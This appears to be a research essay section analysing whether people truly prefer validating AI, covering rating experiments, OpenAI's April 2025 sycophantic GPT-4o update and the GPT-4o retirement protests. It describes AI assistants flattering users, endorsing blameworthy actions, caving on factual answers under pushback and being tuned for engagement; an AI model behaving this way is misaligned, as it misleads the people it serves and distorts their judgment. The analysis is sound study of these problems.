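Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer to the same request at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

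These proportions don't show how common each kind is among raters in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases partly by judging for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Their estimates of how often ratings conflict vary widely. The main text gives 19.9% of closely matched pairs in PRISM, while an appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold but with a far larger pool of pairs.

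Their other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of requests that were close to paraphrases, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

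Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the majority verdict. For each rater, they compared how much her ratings varied within a topic, such as child harm, with how much they varied within random sets of her ratings. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority label between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of the requests.

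Their appendix supports a smaller figure. In simulated panels of five raters, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, although only the 17 measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

Even the smaller figure may overstate the problem for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, where a few votes can change the majority. The score also penalises some careful raters. Requests on the same topic differ in how harmful they are, so the ratings of someone who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones will vary more than those of someone who gives them all 90.

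Neither dataset was designed to study validation, but the same problems could affect the test with the lunch-delivery plan. Suppose half the raters have no view and choose at random, while the other half are mistaken and choose the flattering comment 70% of the time. Together they choose it 60% of the time. After the correction, the random half stay at 50% and the mistaken half fall to 35%, so the overall rate is about 43%. Against the baseline of 35%, this looks like a taste for validation with b at about 0.3, although none of the raters has one.

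Constructed preferences can be even more misleading. Suppose raters who know about the wages choose the flattering comment 85% of the time when they happen to be thinking about encouragement, but 35% of the time when they are thinking about accuracy. If each is equally likely, they choose it 60% of the time both before and after the correction, just as the validation-seeking raters do. Changing the wording of the question would reveal the difference, because the same person might give opposite answers to "Which comment would help her more?" and "Which comment would she rather hear?"

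Consistency checks alone can't identify a preference for validation either. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will pass these checks while answering a different question from the one the developer intended. A rater who believes the flawed plan is sound will also pass. To identify a preference for validation, a researcher has to correct the rater's mistake and then ask the question again in different words.

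A developer might reply that an unstable preference is still a preference. If someone chooses encouragement in 75% of contexts, training could treat this as a weak preference for encouragement. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument when her choices vary because she weighs real considerations differently on different occasions. They object when her choices depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, because a model trained on those choices would learn to exploit the way the question was asked.

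## Do people choose a validating AI for the validation?

Since 2025, several research teams have had people talk to AI assistants that differ in how readily they agree, and then rate them. People usually rate the affirming assistant higher than one that disagrees, and most choose it when given the choice. But the researchers mainly wanted to know how popular affirmation is and how it affects people. To learn why people like it, we have to check whether each result could also come from people misjudging the quality of the advice.

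### A choice between three assistants

The most direct test is the last of five experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and discuss it for three turns with each of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, labeled Models A, B and C. One affirmed the user's views and reasoning, one stayed impartial, and one looked for flaws in what the user said. Participants did not know which was which. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming assistant, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The researchers found no detectable effect of the topic or of which assistant participants tried first on this result.

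People who chose the affirming assistant were more likely than the other two groups to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging assistant to say their choice was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. Similar shares of all three groups said their choice gave the most useful advice.

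However, the people who chose the affirming assistant did not say its advice was worse. Someone who felt understood and believed she was getting the best advice available would have given the same answers.

In an earlier experiment in the series, the researchers randomly assigned 391 people to discuss a personal situation with either the affirming assistant or the neutral one, and then to rate the support they received. The affirming assistant scored higher on esteem support (by 0.73 standard deviations), emotional support (0.54), and certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next (0.39). The difference on informational support was only 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance.

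If the 500 people who compared assistants felt the same way, the assistants seemed about equally informative to them, and the affirmation decided their choice. This resembles the test with two equally accurate comments, where preferring the validating one is a sign of taste.

Participants chose the affirming assistant 54.6% of the time and the other two an average of 22.7% each, so they preferred it by roughly ln(54.6/22.7), or 0.88 in log-odds. If they saw no difference in the quality of the advice, all of this is b, the extra attraction of being validated. They would then still lean towards the affirming assistant if they knew its advice was worse, provided the difference was less than 0.88.

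There are several reasons to be careful with this number. The assistants seemed equally informative, but participants had no way to check whether they were, and nobody told them which assistant would have affirmed whatever they said. The neutral assistant may also have come across as cold, even though all three had the same instructions about tone. Language models tend to affirm people without being told to, so Ibrahim and colleagues had the model edit each neutral reply to remove any validating language, which may have made the replies less friendly.

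The wording of the question could matter too. "Which would you most want to continue talking to?" prompts people to think about whose company they would enjoy. Some of them might have named a different assistant if asked whose advice they would follow.

People also seem to want something different from AI when they think about it beforehand. In the first experiment of the series, 228 people rated how important several kinds of support would be in a conversation about their situation, either with someone close to them or with an AI. They rated emotional support (by 0.77 standard deviations) and esteem support (by 0.64) as much more important from a person than from an AI, but valued information equally from both. This could mean that, on reflection, people don't want validation from an AI. Or they may have expected an AI to be bad at it, and changed their minds after trying one that was good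 at it.

### When agreement looks like good judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Each participant saw and rated either an affirming reply or a critical one, and was not offered a choice between them.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong in each case. The preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes the texts. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply saying either that he was in the wrong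 or that he wasn't. In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns.

People rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They also trusted the source of the affirming replies more, both as a competent adviser (6 to 8%) and as a moral one (6 to 9%), and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions.

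They also rated themselves as more in the right, by 25% when they discussed their own conflicts and by 43% and 62% in the two experiments with imagined ones. Their willingness to apologise or make amends was 10%, 21% and 28% lower, in the same order. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

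These effects on belief make it hard to treat the ratings as evidence of a taste for validation. A man who now believes he did nothing wrong at Christmas should think well of a reply that says so, even if he wants only the truth. If he is wrong, his high rating is rater error. The forum's verdict gives some reason to think he is wrong, although it is less certain evidence of a mistake than a missing wage bill.

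In the live conversations, some participants may have been right to give the critical assistant a low rating. Its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which either side could have a reasonable case, so some of the participants it condemned had presumably behaved well.

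A neutral assistant would have helped to separate the appeal of affirmation from the unpleasantness of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked one, and report that people often took neutral replies as affirming. Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirming and neutral assistants in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the affirming assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users of the neutral one. The two teams measured different things, but some of the effect on judgment in the *Science* study may have come from the critical assistant.

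Many participants apparently did not notice that the affirming assistant was taking their side. Cheng and colleagues report that people frequently called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". "Frequently" may be too strong, since such remarks appeared in 7% of participants' written reflections on the affirming AI in the preprint. But nobody had asked about objectivity, so more people may have thought it without writing it down. The figure for the critical AI, which was there to condemn them, was 8%, which was not significantly different.

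In the experiment with 801 people that measured perceived objectivity, affirmation made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, and both effects were larger among those who thought the adviser was objective. This is what we would expect if people take agreement as independent confirmation. But the researchers did not control who saw the adviser as objective, and people who already felt sure they were right might have been more likely to see an agreeing adviser that way.

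The same mistake seems to be more pronounced in politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the first had 1,083 Americans discuss gun control with a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot validated some people's views, questioned others' beliefs, and had no special instructions for a third group, while a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used a newer model and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

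People consistently preferred the validating chatbots to the disagreeing ones and chose to interact with them. They also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the validating chatbots had been told to take the user's side. A person who sees them this way and wants an unbiased source will choose the validating chatbot even if she doesn't value validation. Similarly, readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of the news think better of a source when it reports what they already expected.

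The third experiment, with 1,183 people, offers better evidence that people like validation itself, because Rathje and colleagues separated it from facts. Some chatbots presented facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. People's attitudes became more extreme and more certain mainly because of one-sided facts, whereas their enjoyment of the conversation depended mainly on validation.

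That enjoyment is hard to explain as a mistake about the facts, because it came from the part of the conversation that did least to change people's minds. But enjoying a conversation doesn't show that people would choose it with full knowledge.

### Agreement or kindness

An assistant that tells people they are right usually does so nicely, and people may be rewarding the tone more than the verdict. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and verdict separately in one of their experiments with imagined disputes, which had 804 participants. Both the affirming and the critical replies came in a plain, machine-like version and a warm version that sounded like a close friend. The warm critical reply to the man who announced the pregnancy told him that he was in the wrong but would handle things better next time.

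In the preprint, agreement raised moral trust by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the replies were plain, but made practically no difference when they were warm (0.61 − 0.63 = −0.02). Warm replies also reduced the benefit of agreement for the quality rating, from 0.64 to 0.22 on a seven-point scale, and for the intention to return, from 0.83 to 0.26. In the *Science* version, which corrects for the number of comparisons, only the result for moral trust remains statistically significant, so the other two are only suggestive.

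If the pattern is real, kind criticism can win much of the approval that people otherwise give to agreement. People would then want validation of their feelings and good intentions, which an assistant can give without misjudging what they did. A reward model trained on their votes might still learn to reward agreement if the training data contain few examples of kind criticism.

Tone, however, had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Validating replies were about as convincing in a machine-like style as in a friendly one.

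*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), by Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain of Duke University, has the same difficulty. They instructed one assistant to value accuracy over agreement, to keep its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it, and to stay respectful. Participants who discussed policy questions with it nevertheless gave it an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic assistant.

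The assistant may have phrased its disagreements badly, or people may experience disagreement as disrespect however an assistant phrases it. Naveed and Fain can't tell which, because their instructions changed both how much the assistant agreed and how it expressed agreement.

### How much agreement is enough

Someone who always wants more validation should be happiest with the assistant that offers the most. Naveed and Fain compared four assistants, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: an objective one, a strongly sycophantic one, a mildly sycophantic one that could gently raise concerns, and a default one with no special instructions about agreement. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three questions with one of the four: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should be standard, and whether governments should ban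 single-use plastics.

They also put the assistants through standard tests without human participants. In one test, they described the same conflict from each side and recorded how often an assistant told both parties they had done nothing wrong. In another, they measured how often an assistant still gave the right answer to a factual question after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The table shows these results next to the ratings from the 200 participants. The ratings use five-point scales, and the table gives each assistant's lead over the objective one.

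| Assistant | Sides with both parties to a conflict | Correct after repeated challenges | Lead in respect | Lead in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19% | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 25% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 41% | 45% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 63% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Participants liked the default assistant considerably more than the objective one, but they did not like either sycophantic assistant significantly more than the default. They also trusted the objective assistant 0.52 points less than the default.

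The policy questions had no right answers, and the participants never saw the factual test on which the strongly sycophantic assistant did so badly. As Naveed and Fain point out, the accuracy figures therefore do not mean that people knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant.

The default assistant may already have been agreeable enough that extra agreement didn't raise satisfaction. Its average satisfaction rating was 4.41 out of 5, which left little room to improve. With about 50 people per assistant, the study could also have missed small differences. Some participants may have found the extra flattery off-putting, as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* would lead us to expect for obsequious replies.

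Perhaps people mainly dislike being contradicted, and care less about receiving more praise. Participants' confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 3.6% with the default. People who become less sure of their views may blame the assistant for the discomfort. But dislike of contradiction cannot explain everything, since most people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the affirming assistant even though a neutral one that did not challenge them was available. The two results are compatible if people want some affirmation and default assistants already provide it.

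Default assistants affirm people much more often than human advisers do, and the gap is larger than the best-known figure suggests. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often". This gap is in percentage points. The counts in the preprint show that on general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear position, while the models did so in between 77% and 94%, with an average of 87%. That average is 48 points higher than the human rate, or more than twice as high, whereas a relative increase of 49% would have put it at only about 58%. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* (2026) likewise puts the individual models 38 to 55 points above the human baseline.

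Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) explains that the 49% combines these requests with posts from the Reddit forum. The researchers used only posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, so the human rate of affirmation was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, a gap of 51 points. The average of 48 and 51, weighted by the number of prompts, is about 49.

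The comparison leaves out answers that took no clear position, which made up 57 to 86% of each model's answers to the advice requests and 68% of the human ones. When these answers are included, Mistral-7B, a small model, endorsed the user's action slightly less often than people did (11% against 12%), but most of the other models still endorsed it more often than people did.

People who regularly use such assistants may have come to expect this level of affirmation. If so, participants who used the objective assistant could have been comparing it with the AI they were used to, and some of its low ratings might reflect surprise. An experiment with people who had never used an AI assistant could check this, but they are becoming hard to find.

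Naveed and Fain also tested feedback on people's own work, which is closer to the lunch-delivery plan. They had 198 people draft two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and then revise them with feedback from one of the four assistants. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. All four groups improved, by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and their final scores did not differ significantly after adjustment for the quality of the first drafts. People who used the objective assistant added about 15 words to each email, while those who used the mildly sycophantic one added about 7.

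Someone who prefers the flattering assistant for emails like these may not be making a mistake, since the flattery seems to do her little harm. But the emails were easy, and being nice could do much more harm when an assistant is responding to a business plan with a serious flaw.

### After three weeks

People might enjoy validation from an AI at first and then tire of it, especially if they notice that it never stops. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They assigned some to have 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, while a control group had no assistant. Participants picked from 16 topics, most of which involved a possibly unwise choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers included such topics because validating these choices could do harm.

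The affirming assistant kept its appeal over the three weeks. People consistently felt better understood by it than by the other two assistants, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. The feeling of being understood even grew, although the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations. Each week, participants also rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for the affirming assistant than for the neutral one.

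This makes it less likely that people chose the affirming assistant in the shorter experiment because of a passing mood. But a mistaken belief could last just as long, since these participants had no more chance than the others to learn that their assistant affirmed everyone.

The researchers also examined what might explain why people were more inclined to consult the affirming assistant. In their statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good for 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100% and do not measure each factor's separate contribution. Greater certainty did not explain the effect.

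Some of the participants who cited helpfulness may have been mistaken about it. The researchers' content analysis found that the affirming assistant's advice was more self-focused and showed less concern for other people, but participants found it more helpful and were more inclined to act on it. A person who neglects her sleep and finds it helpful to hear that this is fine may be wrong about what helps her. She may also mean by "helpful" that the conversation cheered her up, in which case her rating is accurate but we learn little from it about the advice.

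If people valued validation because it improves their opinion of themselves, as in Köszegi's model, three weeks of it should have improved that opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant change in how favourably participants compared themselves with the average person. Rathje and colleagues did find that, after brief political conversations, participants compared themselves more favourably on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The boost may be short-lived, or it may depend on the subject or on the assistant used for comparison. If it fades, people who keep coming back are probably enjoying the conversation itself more than any lasting change in how they see themselves.

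The affirming assistant may also have made interactions with other people less satisfying. Participants who used it rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral assistant, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. A narrower gap between how well the AI and the people in their lives seemed to understand them statistically explained 41% of this difference. Using a validating AI might therefore create some of the preference for it, so a survey of experienced users could find a stronger preference for validation than they had at first.

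### The choice after disclosure

Participants in these experiments chose without first being told what each assistant would do and where its advice was worse. No other experiment found so far gives people this information before they choose. Ibrahim and colleagues leave to future work whether disclosing an assistant's style, or warning about its effects, would change people's preferences.

At the end of their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues told participants that the assistant's position had been assigned in advance and was not a real judgment of their behaviour. Participants had already given their ratings, and the researchers did not ask for new ones, so the experiment can't show whether the disclosure would have changed them. Liang and colleagues did collect a second set of ratings in their study of shopping advice, but their chatbot had misled people about products. In the preprint,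 Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, just as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere.

One of their experiments told participants whether a reply came from a person or an AI, but not that the AI would have said the same to anyone. Participants gave lower ratings to replies they thought an AI had written, but affirmation affected their judgment about as much either way.

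Researchers could repeat the choice between three assistants after telling participants that the affirming one takes everyone's side and that its advice is worse than the others' by 0.6, the disadvantage we assumed for the flattering comment on the lunch-delivery plan. If the 54.6% who originally chose it had mistaken affirmation for better advice and did not value affirmation for itself, its share should fall to about 22%. If they had thought all three equally informative and simply liked being affirmed, its share should fall only to about 40%. The assistant would lose its majority in either case, so researchers would have to use the size of the drop to tell the two explanations apart.

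The disclosure would be difficult to write for a family quarrel, because someone would first have to establish which advice was worse, and a participant who rejects that judgment may understand her family better than the researcher does. It would be easier for a business plan, where the researcher can point to the missing wages.

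## What did users do when ChatGPT became more validating and then less?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people much more than before, and withdrew it within days. In August it replaced GPT-4o with a less agreeable model, and so many users protested that it soon brought GPT-4o back. People seem to have objected both to more validation and to less. OpenAI changed other things at the same time, so neither episode isolates the effect of validation as well as an experiment could. But both changes reached hundreds of millions of people who were using ChatGPT for their own purposes.

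### The April update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

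Suppose the honest comment on the lunch-delivery plan scores 2 points higher than the flattering one on the primary signal, but 3 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest comment leads by 1 point overall. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering comment leads by half a point.

Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone disliked HH because it validated people in over-the-top language and did too much to keep them talking.

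OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a new version had to pass, so it had to weigh good figures from users against a few experts' impressions. It relied on the figures, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update reached everyone by 25 April, and complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

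The two accounts differ on how much users' approval was to blame. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause: training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI itself describes user feedback as one of several changes that may have contributed.

### Why the votes and the complaints disagreed

Users may have voted for HH because its answers were better, and merely put up with the flattery. Engineers had also been trying to improve the model's science, coding and intuition, and an A/B test compares whole models, not individual traits.

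The voters and the complainers may also have been different people. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 60% of them preferred HH, 200 million still preferred the old version. If one in a thousand of those complained publicly, that would be 200,000 complaints. People who enjoyed the praise had much less reason to post about it.

OpenAI blamed short-term feedback, and said it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise may please people at first and annoy them later. This explanation fits less well with the finding that HH brought people back more often, or with the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which the affirming assistant kept its appeal. Whether people tire of praise may depend on how blatant it is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the version it restored was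 also too sycophantic, yet that version again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

Some users may have learned from the complaints. A founder pleased to hear that her plan was original might feel differently after reading about the soggy cereal cafe. This is close to the test of labelling the flatterer, but nobody controlled who read the complaints, and we don't know how many people who had liked HH changed their minds.

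Finally, someone can give a thumbs-up to a kind reply and still complain that ChatGPT flatters people too much. She may be embarrassed to admit what she enjoys, or she may sincerely want an assistant that doesn't indulge her weakness for compliments. OpenAI could narrow down the explanations by tracking whether individual users who approved of HH in its first days approved of it less after they had used it longer or heard what it was doing.

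### The replacement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts meant to provoke sycophancy fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The company acknowledged that such reductions can make users less satisfied. It also described GPT-5 as less effusive and sparing with emojis, so users got less agreement and a different tone on the same day.

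Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a flood of complaints on Reddit. Some people had lost workflows that relied on the old models, while others felt a personal loss. The writer of one post with 10,000 upvotes said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. By Sunday 10 August, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. It returned for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

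OpenAI also tried to give GPT-5 some of the warmth without the agreement. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes an announcement from that month in which the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

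OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business and education customers kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, it is about 800,000 people.

This figure is a poor measure of how many people want validation. GPT-4o was no longer the default, so people had to pay for it and then select it. Even after they selected it, from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, as Yiwen Wu notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI also says it used the protesters' feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Many people who had missed GPT-4o's manner may have found enough of it in these newer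 models, and the 0.1% would not include them.

### Agreement, warmth or a companion

Users who missed GPT-4o's warmth should be content with another warm model, even if it disagrees with them more often. Users who missed its agreement would not be content with that model, and those who missed GPT-4o as a particular companion would not be content with any other model.

The protesters wrote mostly about relationships and style. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X tagged #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. Some people had named their assistant, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

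Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers. Users' rights came up in 29%, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

None of Wu's categories separates agreement from empathy or a natural style, so these figures can't tell us how many people missed being agreed with. Few would say so anyway. "It understood me" is easier to write than "it told me I was right", and the person writing may not know which of the two she means. (Wu also had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model, sort the posts.)

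The timing suggests that warmth alone was not enough for those who kept protesting. Posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, when OpenAI had already made the newer models warmer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting for *Fortune* that month, still found users complaining that the newer model was cold. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. People have also grown attached to other models, so a familiar voice may be enough for this kind of attachment. Platformer reports that some users missed o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and that about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3, an older family of models from Anthropic.

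Still, validation may be why people came to see GPT-4o as a companion, since participants in the three-week study came to feel more understood by the affirming assistant. The person who misses Rui may miss having someone who always took her side.

Users were angry partly because they had no say. Lai found that 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The posts that mentioned a loss of choice did not contain significantly more language of grief or betrayal. Some of these users might have protested the sudden removal of any model they relied on, even a blunt one.

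People who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag, and a few committed people wrote much of the material studied. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each. The results also depend on where researchers look. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) classified 150 posts about the switch and found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones but 38% of the English ones. The posts are good evidence that some people valued GPT-4o as a companion, but they don't show how common this was among ChatGPT's users.

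### Choosing a personality

After the GPT-5 protest, Altman wrote that the real solution was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more. GPT-5 had come with four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. By January 2026 users could pick a base style such as Friendly and adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm separately.

The share of people who pick each setting would be useful evidence, but OpenAI's announcements of the settings don't include it, and it would be easy to misread. A founder who turns up the warmth has not asked ChatGPT to approve of her business plan. OpenAI says the four original personalities all met its internal standard for limiting sycophancy, so a user who wanted to be told she was always right could not have asked for that by choosing one of them. Someone who leaves the default alone may like it or may never have opened the settings.

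People can also write their own instructions, and many who discuss this online want less flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* estimates that about 8% of the Reddit discussions it examined from the second half of 2025 concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Some users told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning. Others removed any hint of the answer they hoped for from their prompts, or learned to skip the compliments.

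### People who know it is flattery

Users often discover sycophancy by testing for it. One Reddit user deliberately gave ChatGPT weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others put the same question to a different model, or asked it again from the opposite side. These users have information that participants in the experiments lacked, so what they do next is useful evidence.

Some users immediately stopped valuing the praise. One, who had wanted praise that meant something, had been convinced by ChatGPT that a project would succeed, but lost all motivation and quit after learning that it tended to please everyone. Others still welcomed the support, especially people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. A user who claimed to work in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek support, instead of just telling them they were wonderful. This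 kind of validation may suit people with low self-esteem better than general praise because they can accept it without changing their whole view of themselves, which Swann's work suggests they would resist.

The study classified 9.96% of discussions as positive about sycophancy and 9.46% as negative, but this near-tie means little. The researchers searched for discussions using 73 terms, including "letter", "press" and "political", and then counted emotional words. Counting words doesn't reliably distinguish people who liked the flattery from people who were glad it was gone.

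TechRadar's *"I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits"* has the clearest descriptions of people enjoying validation. Claire, one of the people interviewed, finds ChatGPT sycophantic "to the point of being untrustworthy" but enjoys its approval "even as I'm rolling my eyes". Luca, who felt undervalued at work, knew that the chatbot was confirming what he already thought and found it therapeutic anyway. Both knew they were getting validation, but neither says they would accept worse advice to get it. Claire also uses ChatGPT to draft emails and go over things she has already discussed in therapy.

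Everyone in the article who had relied heavily on a chatbot during a difficult period eventually found its validation hollow or exaggerated. Luca turned down the encouragement in his settings. Another user, Abbey, pasted in a conversation with her manager, and the chatbot took the manager's side by accident, which made her realise that it would agree with anybody. The journalist had looked for people who enjoyed validation, so their later disappointment is more surprising than their enjoyment. Their disappointment also suggests that three weeks may be too short to see whether people tire of validation.

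A survey reduces this problem if people join it for reasons other than their views on sycophancy. For *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) paid 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, to answer a survey in August and September 2026 about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Participants disagreed about sycophancy, and some had mixed views. One called chatbots "pandering" and another complained that they act like a "yes man", but both also valued them as a place to vent. Two others who valued them for venting thought they were generally unbiased, so not everyone who liked the support recognised it as one-sided.

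Hobbs and colleagues found that people often valued an agreeable chatbot because they lacked comparable support from other people. Some had friends who would not understand, or lived in communities hostile to them. One participant who liked having somewhere to vent said the chatbot was free, and added, "I'd rather an actual therapist in all cases." The sample is too small to show how common these reasons are, but they complicate what we can infer from someone's use of a validating AI.

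## How strong is the preference in the data that trains models?

In the experiments on validation, researchers instructed the assistants to differ in how much they agreed with the user. Developers mostly train on votes between ordinary answers, which may hardly differ in this way. In the large collections of votes that researchers have examined, people somewhat more often chose the answer that agreed more with the user. But the user was often right, and many voters had no stake in the claim they were judging.

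### An early look at the votes

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula to predict which answer the crowdworkers had chosen:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

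Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that Sharma and colleagues had held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer won, although an assertive tone sometimes mattered more. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so if two answers were otherwise equal, the one closer to the user's views would win at most about 56% of the time. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

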